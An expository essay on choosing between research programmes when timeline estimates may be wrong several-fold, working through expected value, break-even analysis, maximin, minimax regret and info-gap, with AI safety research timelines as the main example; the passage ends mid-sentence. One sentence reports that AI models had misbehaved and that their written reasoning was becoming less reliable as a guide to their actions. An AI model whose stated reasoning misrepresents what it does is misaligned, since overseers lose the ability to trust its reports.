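# Choosing a Research Programme When Its Timeline May Be Wrong by Several-Fold

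## The decision and the two timelines it depends on

A research programme is a body of work that a group pursues over years towards one aim, such as a vaccine or a working fusion reactor. Money and skilled people are scarce, so funding one programme usually means leaving another undone, and the choice often depends on time. If a funder needs a result by a certain year, even a good programme looks pointless if it cannot deliver by then, while a modest one that can becomes more attractive. A funder who reasons this way relies on a timeline estimate, a forecast of when something will happen, which may be a single date or a range of dates with a probability for each.

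A timeline estimate can be wrong by a large multiple. The error factor is the ratio between the estimated time and the true time. Someone who expects an event in 20 years and sees it in 5 is off by a factor of four, and so is someone who expects it in 5 years and waits 20.

### Deadline and lead time

The choice of programme depends on two times. The deadline is when a programme's results stop being useful, and events outside the programme determine it. The lead time is how long the programme needs to produce usable results, which depends on how hard the problem is, how many people work on it, and how many false starts they make.

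Suppose a tenant is choosing between planting fruit trees, which take five years to bear a proper crop, and vegetables, which crop the same summer. She expects to stay ten years, so she plants the trees. After two years the landlord sells the house and she has to leave. She was right about how fast the trees grow, but her deadline came five times sooner than she expected, and she gets no fruit. Vegetables would have fed her for two summers. If she had instead expected to stay two years and stayed ten, the same fivefold error would have led her to plant vegetables and miss the fruit the trees would have borne in the later years.

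Errors in lead time can be harder to detect than errors in the deadline. A couple whose baby is due in six months know their deadline to within a few weeks, but not how long the builder will take to add a room. If he promises three months and needs twelve, the baby sleeps in the hall for its first six months, and the couple would have done better to repaint the spare room, which they had thought a poor second best. If he quotes twelve months for a job he could do in three, they repaint the spare room and never find out that they had time for the extension. An exaggerated lead time can put people off the work that would have exposed it, whereas a wrong deadline eventually becomes obvious to everyone.

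Outside news can change how urgent a programme looks without changing the work itself. In December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the National Security Agency separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, although the news had not made the old encryption any quicker to replace.

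### A slow programme and a quick one

Decision theorists lay out a choice like the tenant's as a table, with the available actions down the side, the ways the world might turn out across the top, and the result of each pairing in its cell. Helgeson (2018) points out in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* that someone must draw up this table before a formal decision model can be used, and that drawing it up is a large part of the work.

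A funder must choose between two research programmes, each of which would use the whole budget. The slow programme takes 10 years and is worth 3 if it finishes before the deadline, while the quick one takes 2 years and is worth 1 on the same condition. Only the ratio of these values matters, so the units are arbitrary. The funder's median estimate is that the deadline is 20 years away, which means they think it is as likely to come before then as after.

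| | Deadline before year 2 | Deadline between years 2 and 10 | Deadline after year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow programme | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Quick programme | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The three-to-one ratio is invented but plausible. According to *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay on planning under uncertainty about when AI will transform the world, a person's best option is quite often several times better than the second best, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. The zeros are the harshest assumption in the table, because they make a programme that is nine-tenths complete worth no more than one that never began. Most real programmes produce something useful even if they are not finished.

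If the deadline were certain to fall in year 20, the slow programme would win by 3 to 1 and finish ten years early. That margin depends on two estimates, the deadline and the programme's lead time, and an error in either can shrink it. Suppose the true deadline is a little over 13 years away and the slow programme takes 15 years. Each estimate is then off by a factor of only 1.5, and neither error alone would make the programme miss the deadline, but together they make it almost two years late. A funder who checks the deadline carefully but takes the lead time on trust could therefore still choose a programme that finishes too late.

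### From a date to a distribution

No funder knows that the deadline is 20 years away. An honest forecaster can only offer a probability distribution over the possible dates. The median, which has half the probability on either side of it, is just one point on that distribution and often isn't very informative.

Forethought's essay illustrates this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. The median is 2030. The 80% interval, which excludes the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The forecast gives a 28% chance that such AI will arrive in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later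 still. A planner who assumed it would arrive in the most likely term would be ignoring 65% of the probability.

Given a probability distribution, the usual way to compare options is by expected value, which weights an option's value in each possible case by the probability of that case and adds up the results. Forethought applies this to writing a book. A book takes about five years to go from first plan to real influence, and the essay's writer puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. If the book is worth nothing in that event and its full value otherwise, the deadline reduces its expected value by about a fifth, far less than people tend to assume when they say there is no time for books.

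In the funder's case, the slow programme's expected value is 3 times the chance that the deadline falls after year 10, and the quick programme's is 1 times the chance that it falls after year 2. The median of 20 years doesn't determine either chance. One funder with that median might think there is a 5% chance that the deadline falls before year 10, while another with the same median might think the chance is 40%. The slow programme is then worth 2.85 to the first funder and 1.8 to the second.

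### Dates too early and dates too late

If the funder's estimate of the deadline is several times too late, the whole loss comes at once. Suppose the funder expects the deadline in 20 years and chooses the slow programme, but the deadline arrives in year 5. The slow programme is then half done and worth 0, while the quick one would have been worth 1. By definition, nothing the funder does after the deadline can make up the loss.

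In the opposite error, the funder expects 5 years and chooses the quick programme, but the deadline arrives in year 20. The yield is 1 when it could have been 3, a loss of 2 compared with a loss of 1 in the first error. This larger loss is easier to repair, because the quick programme ends in year 2, and a funder who notices the error and finds new money by year 10 can still complete the slow programme. The smaller loss may also matter more, since going from nothing to something may be worth more than going from something to plenty. For a town below a dam, having no flood defence instead of a modest one is much worse than having a modest one instead of a good one.

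Dates that are too early also do harm that this kind of table leaves out. They discourage people from starting things that take years, such as a new field of study, an organisation or a doctorate. Forethought's essayist nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, a book about the largest risks to humanity, for fear that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work) was too close. There was time, and readers now working on those risks have credited the book with bringing them into the field. This is one person's account of a gamble that succeeded, so it can't show how often such gambles succeed. The essayist also warns that if a widely quoted year passes without AGI, the public may dismiss the people who named that year, who would then have less influence when AGI does arrive.

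### Deep uncertainty

Calculating expected value requires probabilities that the decision-makers are willing to use, but often they have none, or each party has its own. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, define deep uncertainty as the condition in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the likelihood of future events or the best model for relating actions to consequences. A more recent definition, in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, adds disagreement about how to value the outcomes. In a choice between research programmes, the probabilities are usually the first problem, since two informed people may hold quite different distributions for the deadline. The model can also be in doubt, since nobody may be sure that the slow programme would do the good its backers expect, even if it finished on time.

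Lempert and colleagues contrast their approach with what they call predict-then-act, which means forming a best estimate of the future and then picking the action that suits it. This works well when the prediction is accurate and nobody disputes it. Otherwise, they argue, it leads either to gridlock, as people fight over the projection and neglect the options, or to overconfidence and a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

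In one case that Lempert and colleagues describe, the conclusion depended on a single assumption. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress guaranteed insurers against very large terrorist losses, and in 2007 it debated whether to renew the guarantee. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that, after a large attack, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption about those payments reversed the result. Their account comes from RAND, whose own analysis reached the opposite conclusion from the two agencies, so it is hardly neutral. The recommendation in a research plan can likewise depend entirely on a deadline fixed at the start.

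### Why AI safety research is the main case

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is meant to be in place before very capable AI arrives, so that arrival is its deadline. Forethought puts the threshold at the point where AI changes civilisation, for instance by doubling the global rate of technological progress, and expects serious disruption to plans that mature later. The threshold is blurred, and people may disagree about whether the world has crossed it. Estimates of the date differ by decades. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, while an expert panel forecast described in Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) has a median of 2050. Estimates can also change greatly with the wording of the question. In a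 survey covered in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task by 2042, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2098.

Both times appear in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Interpretability is the attempt to understand what goes on inside an AI model. Amodei bet strongly that the field would produce a reliable way of diagnosing problems in advanced models within 5 to 10 years, which is a lead time. He also warned that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Under the funder's table, a programme that finishes in 2030 at the earliest is worth nothing if the deadline is 2027.

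Amodei concluded instead that interpretability deserved more effort, because he thought the race was "not an all-or-nothing matter" and each partial advance would help. If that is right, the zeros in the table are wrong for this programme. He also thought people could change both timelines. More researchers would shorten the lead time. Limits on chip exports to China might put democratic countries a year or two ahead, and they could use part of that time to let interpretability catch up before they built the most powerful systems.

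By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift over the previous year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It attributes the shift to present needs rather than a new AGI forecast. Models had misbehaved in ways that needed investigation, and their written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide to what they were doing. A team can therefore shorten its research horizon without revising its estimate of when AGI will arrive.

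## Theory: how large an error it takes to change the choice

### Expected value under a deadline

Each of the funder's expected values is the worth of finishing multiplied by the chance of finishing before the deadline. *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks* (2013), a paper on how long a computer should spend preparing a problem before solving it, derives the same product for the reverse case, where the deadline is known and the working time is uncertain. If every option were worth the same, the funder could pick the one most likely to finish in time. The slow programme is worth considering only because finishing it is worth three times as much as finishing the quick one.

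The simplest distribution to work with is the exponential, which assumes that if the deadline has not yet arrived, the chance of its arriving in the next year is always the same. The median, m, determines the whole distribution, and the chance that the deadline is still ahead after L years is 2^(−L/m). With the funder's median of 20 years, the slow programme has a 71% chance of getting the ten years it needs, so it is worth 3 × 0.707 = 2.12. The quick programme has a 93% chance of getting its two years, so it is worth 0.93.

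A constant yearly risk is a strong assumption. *On Risk and Time Pressure* (2021) points out that it keeps time pressure constant, whereas the pressure from a date known in advance grows as the date approaches. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) notes the odd consequence that a person who sees good reason to put off a task under an exponential deadline will see the same reason indefinitely, unless something besides the date changes. For the funder, the median is still 20 years away after five uneventful years. That may be reasonable for a deadline that depends on an unpredictable breakthrough, but it poorly describes a treaty date or a launch window.

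### Sensitivity analysis and the break-even point

Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and records what happens to the result. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for comparing spending proposals, requires it for any preferred option. Its companion volume, *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), applies it to an invented scheme called Willow, which costs £2 million at the start and has a net benefit of £582,000. The net benefit falls to £507,000 if equipment costs are 20% higher than forecast, and to £432,000 if they are 40% higher. Willow is worth doing in either case, so the decision doesn't need to wait for a better forecast of equipment costs.

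Threshold analysis solves for the value of an uncertain input at which two options are equally good, beyond which the decision would change. HM Treasury calls this the switching value in its manual, and it is also known as the break-even point. For Willow, HM Treasury sets the net benefit to zero and finds that the initial investment would have to reach £2,582,000, an overrun of 29%.

Here is a sensitivity analysis of the funder's choice, in which only the median deadline changes.

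| Median deadline | Slow programme | Quick programme | Loss from choosing the slow one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 2.75 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 20 years | 2.12 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 10 years | 1.50 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 5 years | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| 4 years | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 2 years | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

If the right median is 80 years rather than 20, the funder has made a fourfold error and still chosen correctly. Halving the median to 10 years doesn't change the choice either, which changes only when the median falls to around 5 years.

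To find the exact point, let R be the ratio of the two values (here 3), L the slow programme's lead time and S the quick one's. The programmes are equally good when R × 2^(−L/m) = 2^(−S/m). Multiplying both sides by 2^(L/m) gives the break-even rule:

R = 2^((L−S)/m)

Taking logarithms to base 2 and rearranging gives m = (L − S) / log₂R. For the funder this is 8 / 1.585, or 5.05 years, so the original estimate of 20 years has to be too long by a factor of about four before the quick programme becomes the better choice. The rule uses only the difference between the lead times. With the same ratio of values, the choice between programmes taking 20 and 12 years would also switch at 5.05 years, although both would be worth much less.

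The factor of four depends on the invented numbers. If the slow programme were worth only 1.5 times as much as the quick one, the switch would come at a median of 13.7 years, and an error factor of 1.5 would be enough to change the choice. If the slow programme were worth ten times as much, the median would have to fall to 2.4 years, an error factor of about eight. By the same rule, at a median of 20 years the slow programme needs to be worth only 1.32 times as much as the quick one, so the funder could have overestimated its value by a factor of more than two and still be right to choose it.

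When the funder has more options, a smaller error can change which is best, though the funder also loses less by being slightly wrong. *A Computationally Efficient Method for Probabilistic Parameter Threshold Analysis*, which concerns choices between medical treatments, defines a threshold as a point where two options are equally good and no other is better. Suppose the funder could also back a third programme that takes 5 years and is worth 2. It becomes better than the slow programme once the median drops below 8.5 years, an error factor of 2.3, and stays better than the quick programme until the median falls to 3 years.

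### What a wrong choice costs

At a median of 5 years, the funder should choose the quick programme, but staying with the slow one loses less than 0.01, or about 1% of the value available. The loss is small because 5 years is close to a break-even point, where the two options are equally good. The loss grows with the error. Staying with the slow programme loses a quarter of the value available at a median of 4 years, and four-fifths at 2 years.

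Analysts who look only at whether an input could cross its threshold tend to worry too much. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, argued that the usual measures "can dramatically overstate" how sensitive a decision is, because they count changes of decision and ignore how little is often at stake. They proposed instead measuring the expected value of perfect information, which is how much better the decision-maker would do, on average, by learning an input's true value before choosing. It equals the probability that learning the value would change the decision, multiplied by the average gain when it does.

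The two measures can give very different results. Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, reworked a published comparison of treatments for a throat cancer, in which the best treatment offered 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The original analysts had judged the choice at least somewhat sensitive to five inputs. Felli and Hazen found that exact knowledge of any one of the five would have added less than 1.2% to those 108 weeks. The input most worth knowing, the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, was not among the five. Felli and Hazen estimated the probability distributions from ranges and comments in the original article, so the 1.2% figure is approximate.

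The same calculation shows how much a better forecast is worth to the funder. Suppose two forecasting teams give medians of 20 and 5 years, and the funder thinks each equally likely to be right. Finding out which is right would be worth only 0.004, against an expected value of 1.44 for the slow programme. If the second team's median were 2 years instead of 5, finding out would be worth 0.20, or 18% of the slow programme's expected value, which falls to 1.11. The funder should therefore start work without settling the dates in the first case, but has good reason to investigate them further in the second.

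### Errors in the lead time

Solving the break-even rule for the slow programme's lead time gives L = S + m × log₂R. With a median deadline of 20 years, the slow programme is the better choice unless it needs more than about 33.7 years. The funder's estimate of 10 years can therefore be too short by a factor of about 3.4 without changing the choice. Even at 33 years, the slow programme is still the better choice because it has nearly a one-in-three chance of finishing before the deadline, and its success is worth three times as much as the fast programme's.

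Errors in both estimates can add up, as they did in the earlier case of a programme that finished two years late. If the deadline comes sooner than the funder thinks and the work takes longer, each by the same factor, a factor of 1.9 is enough to change the choice. Research can plausibly take twice as long as planned. HM Treasury tells officials to assume that projects typically take longer than planned, and to lengthen their estimates at the outset based on how far similar projects have overrun.

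Adding up the median durations of a programme's stages can introduce another error. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that when each stage has a small chance of taking very long, the median of the total is greater than the sum of the medians. For example, Greenblatt's median dates for two AI milestones are about 3.5 years apart, but Greenblatt's median for the wait between them is only about 1.75 years, provided the first arrives before 2035. A funder who adds up the medians that teams report will therefore get a lead time that is too short, even if every team answers honestly.

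Uncertainty about the lead time can nevertheless favour the slow programme. Suppose the programme is equally likely to take 5 or 15 years, so the average is still 10. With a median deadline of 20 years, its expected value rises only from 2.12 to 2.15. With a median of 5 years, it rises from 0.75 to 0.94, above the quick programme's 0.76. When time is short, most of a slow programme's value comes from the chance that it finishes early, which a single figure for the lead time leaves out.

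### A certain date and a spread of dates

A funder who plans on one certain date is more sensitive to error. Moving that date from year 20 to year 5 cuts the slow programme's value from 3 to 0, whereas the same fourfold change in an exponential median cuts it only from 2.12 to 0.75. The single-date planner also switches programmes after a smaller error, a factor of two, which brings the date to year 10. The slow programme loses all its value at that point, as the date moves from just after year 10 to just before it.

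People who plan around a single date are likely to change course too often. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post from April 2025, urges readers to stop debating dates and pick work that makes sense on any timeline. One reader replied that people plan too much around a median year, and that planning around a distribution leads to more robust actions. In the funder's case, the reader is right. A planner who uses a single deadline estimate of 8 years drops the slow programme, but an exponential distribution with a median of 8 years still favours it by 1.26 to 0.84.

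When a forecast is a distribution, it can be sound even if the deadline comes well before the median. An exponential distribution with a median of 20 years gives a 16% chance that the deadline falls within five years. If it does, the funder loses the slow programme, but one early deadline is only weak evidence that the median was wrong.

A common alternative to the exponential is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the deadline is as likely to come in less than half the median time as in more than double it. A second number, σ, sets how widely the dates spread. In the near-tie at a median of 5 years, a log-normal with σ = 1 gives the slow programme 0.73 and the quick one 0.82. With σ = 1.5 the figures are 0.97 and 0.73, so the slow programme is clearly better. The median is the same in both cases, but the wider distribution puts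 32% of the probability beyond year 10, against 24% for the narrower one.

The table below starts each distribution at a median of 20 years and shortens the median, keeping the proportional spread the same, until the quick programme becomes the better choice.

| Distribution | Range holding the middle 80% at the start | Median at the switch | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain date | 20 years exactly | 10 years | 2.0 |
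| Log-normal, σ = 0.5 | 11 to 38 years | 8.1 years | 2.5 |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 6 to 72 years | 5.6 years | 3.5 |
| Exponential | 3 to 66 years | 5.05 years | 4.0 |
| Log-normal, σ = 1.5 | 3 to 137 years | 2.75 years | 7.3 |

In these cases, a less certain forecaster needs a larger revision before switching, because a wider spread makes the slow programme's value depend less on the median. The programme is still worth less at the start under the widest log-normal (2.03, with a median of 20 years) than under the narrowest (2.75, with the same median).

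Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive tend to be wide. Forethought's essay gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years from now. The later end of that interval is about 33 times the earlier end, which is a wider spread than the exponential's but narrower than the log-normal's with σ = 1.5. Someone that uncertain, choosing between programmes like the funder's, would rarely have reason to switch because a new model or survey had moved the median by a few years.

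### Do precise AI timelines matter?

Greenblatt has argued that moderate differences in AI timelines, such as a median of 15 years versus 6, matter little for deciding what to do. In Greenblatt's view, a rise from 20% to 50% in the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within three years could make a substantial difference. Zvi (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, agreed. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen replied that this was simply wrong and gave an example from fundraising.

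Benson-Tilsen advocates reprogenetics, the engineering of genes that children inherit, in the hope of raising people intelligent enough to find a way to survive AGI. Benson-Tilsen reported that funders had declined several times to support this because they thought AGI was coming too soon. If they meant something like a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years, it should matter to them whether the right figure is 90% or 40%. A programme that needs 20 years has a 10% chance of finishing in time in the first case and a 60% chance in the second, which makes it six times as valuable.

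Both of Greenblatt's judgements hold for the funder's two programmes. The slow programme wins by 1.89 to 0.91 at a median of 15 years, and still wins by 0.94 to 0.79 at 6 years. On an exponential distribution, a 20% chance within three years implies a median of 9.3 years, at which the slow programme wins by 1.43 to 0.86. A 50% chance implies a median of 3 years, at which it loses by 0.30 to 0.63. The two revisions change the median by similar factors (2.5 and 3.1), but only the second crosses the break-even point at 5.05 years.

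Greenblatt made a revision of this kind in a spring 2026 Redwood Research post, raising the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. If the distribution were exponential, that would cut the median from about 12 years to about 6. The slow programme's advantage over the quick one would shrink from a ratio of 1.9 to about 1.2, so the funder would not yet switch, but would after another revision of the same size.

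With a 20-year programme, however, the choice between Greenblatt's two medians makes a large difference. If the median is 15 years, the programme has a 40% chance of finishing in time and must be worth 2.3 times as much as the quick programme to beat it. If the median is 6 years, the chance is 10% and it must be worth 8 times as much. A funder who thinks it is worth five times as much should therefore back it if the median is 15 years and reject it if the median is 6. For a 10-year programme the ratios are 1.4 and 2.5, so fewer choices depend on which median is right. Greenblatt's rule therefore works fairly well for programmes of up to about a decade, but poorly for 20-year ones.

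A sixfold change in worth doesn't necessarily change the decision. With Benson-Tilsen's two probabilities, the 20-year programme must be worth about 8 times as much as the quick one if the chance of AGI is 90%, and 1.6 times as much if it is 40%. If reprogenetics were worth ten times as much as the alternative, even the pessimistic funders should pay for it. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* on the subject argues along these lines, pointing out how few people work on amplifying human intelligence and asking whether the reader would rather be the third person in that field or the 3,000th in AI safety. But it gives no figure for the ratio and describes itself as a collection of arguments on one side. It also concedes that reprogenetics would be "almost totally useless" if AGI came within 15 years, since the children would still be growing up.

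Benson-Tilsen had worked out the effect of timing in more detail in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022). For each possible lead time, the paper calculates the chance that AGI arrives between the earlier and later finishing dates, then averages these chances, weighted by how likely each lead time is. In the main example, a plan to amplify human intelligence produces nothing for 20 years after the method exists, and then needs ten successive research stages averaging two years each. Having the method 10 years from now rather than 15 lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1.8 percentage points if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and by 3.1 points if the chance is 3%.

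The *FAQ* uses a simpler version, in which an intervention saves the world in year 40 instead of year 50. This lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and by about 1 point if it has a 10% chance. Roughly halving the median, from 13.5 years to 6.6, therefore removes four-fifths of the benefit, which supports Benson-Tilsen's case that timelines matter. Benson-Tilsen also argues that a single percentage point is so valuable that the work deserves priority even on the shorter timeline. That doesn't follow without knowing how much the same money would reduce risk elsewhere. The 2022 model assumes that catastrophe is certain without the plan, and that the plan very probably works within about 50 years. More modest assumptions would shrink the benefits for every yearly chance of AGI, but would leave the proportions between them much the same.

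Dates may not be the input that matters most. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compared research aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with research aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. Its first model multiplies three ratios, which colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated. They thought early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival (the median of their answers) and present-day work was 1.5 times as well suited to the early case. They also expected the late case to receive ten times as much work in total, which makes each extra unit of work on it less useful. The product is 3.3 in favour of preparing for early arrival.

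With the other two ratios at their medians, the preference would reverse only if early arrival were less than 0.067 times as likely as late arrival. The colleagues' estimates ran from 0.17 to 1.7, so none of their timelines would have reversed it. Their estimates of the total work ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, and the lowest would have reversed it by bringing the product down to 0.46. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, which assumes that research done now attracts more research later, preparing for late arrival is better by about 1.5 to 1. The break-even likelihood ratio in that model is one third, well inside the range of the colleagues' estimates, so a disagreement about dates could change the choice.

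## Choosing when the probabilities are not agreed

The colleagues who gave Cotton-Barratt their estimates differed tenfold on how likely early AI was compared with late AI. A funder advised by such a group has several probability distributions and no agreed way to combine them. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions "dueling certitudes". Manski argues that a decision-maker with a suitable decision rule can choose sensibly while keeping every hypothesis that the evidence allows.

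Suppose three advisers are each certain when the deadline will fall, but one tells the funder year 5, another year 20 and the third year 80. As before, the slow programme takes ten years and is worth 3, and the quick one takes two years and is worth 1. The table gives each yield, with the regret in brackets. Regret is how much less an option yields in a scenario than the best option for that scenario. The last row assumes that the funder can split the budget and that a share of the money buys the same share of the result.

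| | Year 5 | Year 20 | Year 80 | Lowest yield | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow programme | 0 (1) | 3 (0) | 3 (0) | 0 | 1 |
| Quick programme | 1 (0) | 1 (2) | 1 (2) | 1 | 2 |
| Two thirds slow, one third quick | 0.33 (0.67) | 2.33 (0.67) | 2.33 (0.67) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The slow programme yields 3 whether the deadline is year 20 or year 80, so the fourfold disagreement between those two advisers doesn't affect the choice. Only the probability of the year-5 deadline matters. On expected value, the slow programme is better unless that probability is above two thirds, so someone who puts it at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% would back the same programme. The funder needs another rule only if some advisers put the probability above two thirds and others put it below, or if they won't give probabilities.

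### Maximin

Maximin picks the option whose worst result is best. The slow programme might yield 0, while the quick one yields 1 whichever adviser is right, so maximin picks the quick one.

Maximin takes no account of likelihood. It picks the quick programme whether the year-5 deadline has a probability of 60% or one in a million, and in the second case it gives up two thirds of the expected yield. Ben-Haim, in *Info-Gap Decision Theory (IG)*, reports two standard criticisms. The drawbacks of preparing for the worst case may outweigh the benefits, and worst cases are rare, so people understand them poorly. A planner who uses maximin therefore relies most on the least reliable part of the analysis. Adding a more extreme scenario can also leave maximin unable to separate the programmes. If a fourth adviser names year 1 as the deadline, both have a worst result of 0.

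One reply is to apply maximin to forecasts instead of single dates. Each adviser gives a distribution, and the funder compares the programmes by their lowest expected value under any of these distributions. This takes account of how likely each date is within a forecast, but not how likely each forecast is to be right. With exponential distributions whose medians are 5, 20 and 80 years, the lowest expected value is 0.75 for the slow programme and 0.76 for the quick one, so maximin still picks the quick programme. Compared with the slow programme, that choice gains less than 0.01 in expected value if the 5-year adviser is right and loses 1.77 if the 80-year adviser is right.

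Maximin is easier to defend when the worst result would be ruinous, as it would be for the town below the dam. A funder with many other projects can usually tolerate one that yields nothing.

### Minimax regret

A funder using minimax regret chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. If the funder must back only one programme, that is the slow one, whose maximum regret is 1, compared with 2 for the other.

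Splitting the budget lowers the greatest regret further. Let s be the share given to the slow programme. If the deadline falls in year 5, the funder's regret is s, because that money produced nothing. If it falls later, the regret is 2(1 − s), because each unit of budget in the quick programme produced 1 when it could have produced 3 in the slow one. The two regrets are equal when s is 2/3. Moving money in either direction makes one of them larger, so this split is best, with a greatest regret of 2/3.

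*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula. If A is the most by which one option can beat the other, and B is the most by which it can lose, splitting the budget can reduce the greatest regret to AB/(A + B), which here is 2/3. Without splitting, the lowest achievable figure is the smaller of A and B, which is 1. By this formula, the rule splits the budget whenever each option is better in at least one scenario, however far-fetched, so anyone who gets an unlikely date onto the list can win money for the option that does better under it.

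*Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023), which applies the rule to drug doses, argues for it on the grounds that a decision with small maximum regret is close to the best one in every possible state of the world. The paper considers a planner who can easily split a population and give each fraction a different dose. Research budgets are harder to divide. If the quick programme gets only a third of the money and takes six years instead of two, it too misses a year-5 deadline, and the funder has weakened the slow programme without gaining any protection.

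Under minimax regret, adding an option can also change which existing option is chosen, even if the new one is rejected. Suppose a third team proposes a crash programme that yields 3 if the deadline falls in year 5 and nothing if it falls later. The best possible yield in year 5 is now 3, so the slow programme's greatest regret rises from 1 to 3. The greatest regret is still 2 for the quick programme and is 3 for the crash programme. A funder who must back one programme therefore switches from slow to quick, although neither has changed. A team that preferred the quick programme could exploit this by proposing a crash programme it did not want to run.

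A defender of the rule can reply that regret is meant to depend on what was achievable, and the crash programme does change that. This reply is stronger if the funder can split the budget, because the rule then puts half into the slow programme and half into the crash programme. It is weaker if the choice is all-or-nothing, and the funder should then at least check whether the answer depends on an option that nobody intends to choose.

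### Info-gap

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory starts from the result the decision-maker needs. An info-gap is the difference between what someone knows and what they would need to know to decide responsibly. *Managing innovation dilemmas* (Ben-Haim, 2019) explains that the method requires a model of the situation, a minimum acceptable result and a description of the uncertainty that sets no worst case. The planner first finds the options that would meet the minimum if the best estimate were right, then picks the one that can tolerate the largest error in that estimate and still meet the minimum.

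The table uses the funder's exponential distribution, with a median of 20 years, as the best estimate. It shows the factor by which that median can be too long before each programme's expected value falls below the required minimum.

| Minimum expected value | Slow programme | Quick programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 10 |
| 0.76 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | Never reaches it |

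A funder should choose the quick programme if a value of 0.5 would be enough, and the slow one if they need 0.9. The choice switches at 0.76, the value of both programmes at the break-even median of about 5 years.

Ben-Haim gives an engineering example with the same kind of reversal. Engineers expect a new design for an electric switch to move 6 units under a given force and an established design to move 3, but they know less about the new design's stiffness. The new design tolerates more error than the established one if the switch must move more than 2.4 units, and less if the required movement is smaller. In both examples, a higher requirement leaves less room for error, and a funder who insists on the slow programme's full predicted value of 2.12 has none.

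The choice now depends largely on the minimum result, as it did before on the probabilities. Two people who disagree about the deadline might also disagree about whether 0.5 is enough, although a funder with a legal or contractual obligation may have a clear answer.

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher who has criticised info-gap theory since 2006, objects that it starts from the estimate that is in doubt. His *Review 2-2022* (2022) argues that under deep uncertainty the best estimate may be little more than a wild guess, with no reason to think the truth lies near it. Info-gap nevertheless works outwards from that estimate and stops at the first failure, so an option that failed just beside the estimate would be rated fragile even if it succeeded almost everywhere else. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) calls the unexamined area a "No Man's Land", because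 large parts of it may have no effect on the answer.

The objection matters less for the funder's choice than it first seems. With a required minimum of 0.5, the slow programme is acceptable down to a median of 3.9 years and the quick one down to 2 years, whatever estimate the funder starts from. If the starting estimate is 80 years, it can be too long by a factor of 21 before the slow programme becomes unacceptable, and by a factor of 40 for the quick one. If it is 5 years, the factors are 1.3 and 2.5. The quick programme has the larger margin in both cases because only one quantity is uncertain and a shorter deadline is always worse. If the lead times are uncertain too, the ranking can depend on the starting estimates, and the funder should repeat the analysis from each adviser's figures.

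Sniedovich also says that info-gap is a form of maximin. Ben-Haim distinguishes the two because a planner must specify a worst case to use maximin and a worst tolerable result to use info-gap. Both can be right, because methods with the same mathematical form can require different judgements from their users.

### Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making grew out of arguments at RAND in the 1980s about computer models of combat. In April 1982, as a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, on the grounds that their models offered insight and not predictions. The sceptics wondered what insight was worth if it came from a model whose predictions nobody could trust. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper, Steven Bankes and others went on to develop a way of using such models to find out when a plan would fail.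 The method has five steps, which the funder could follow like this:

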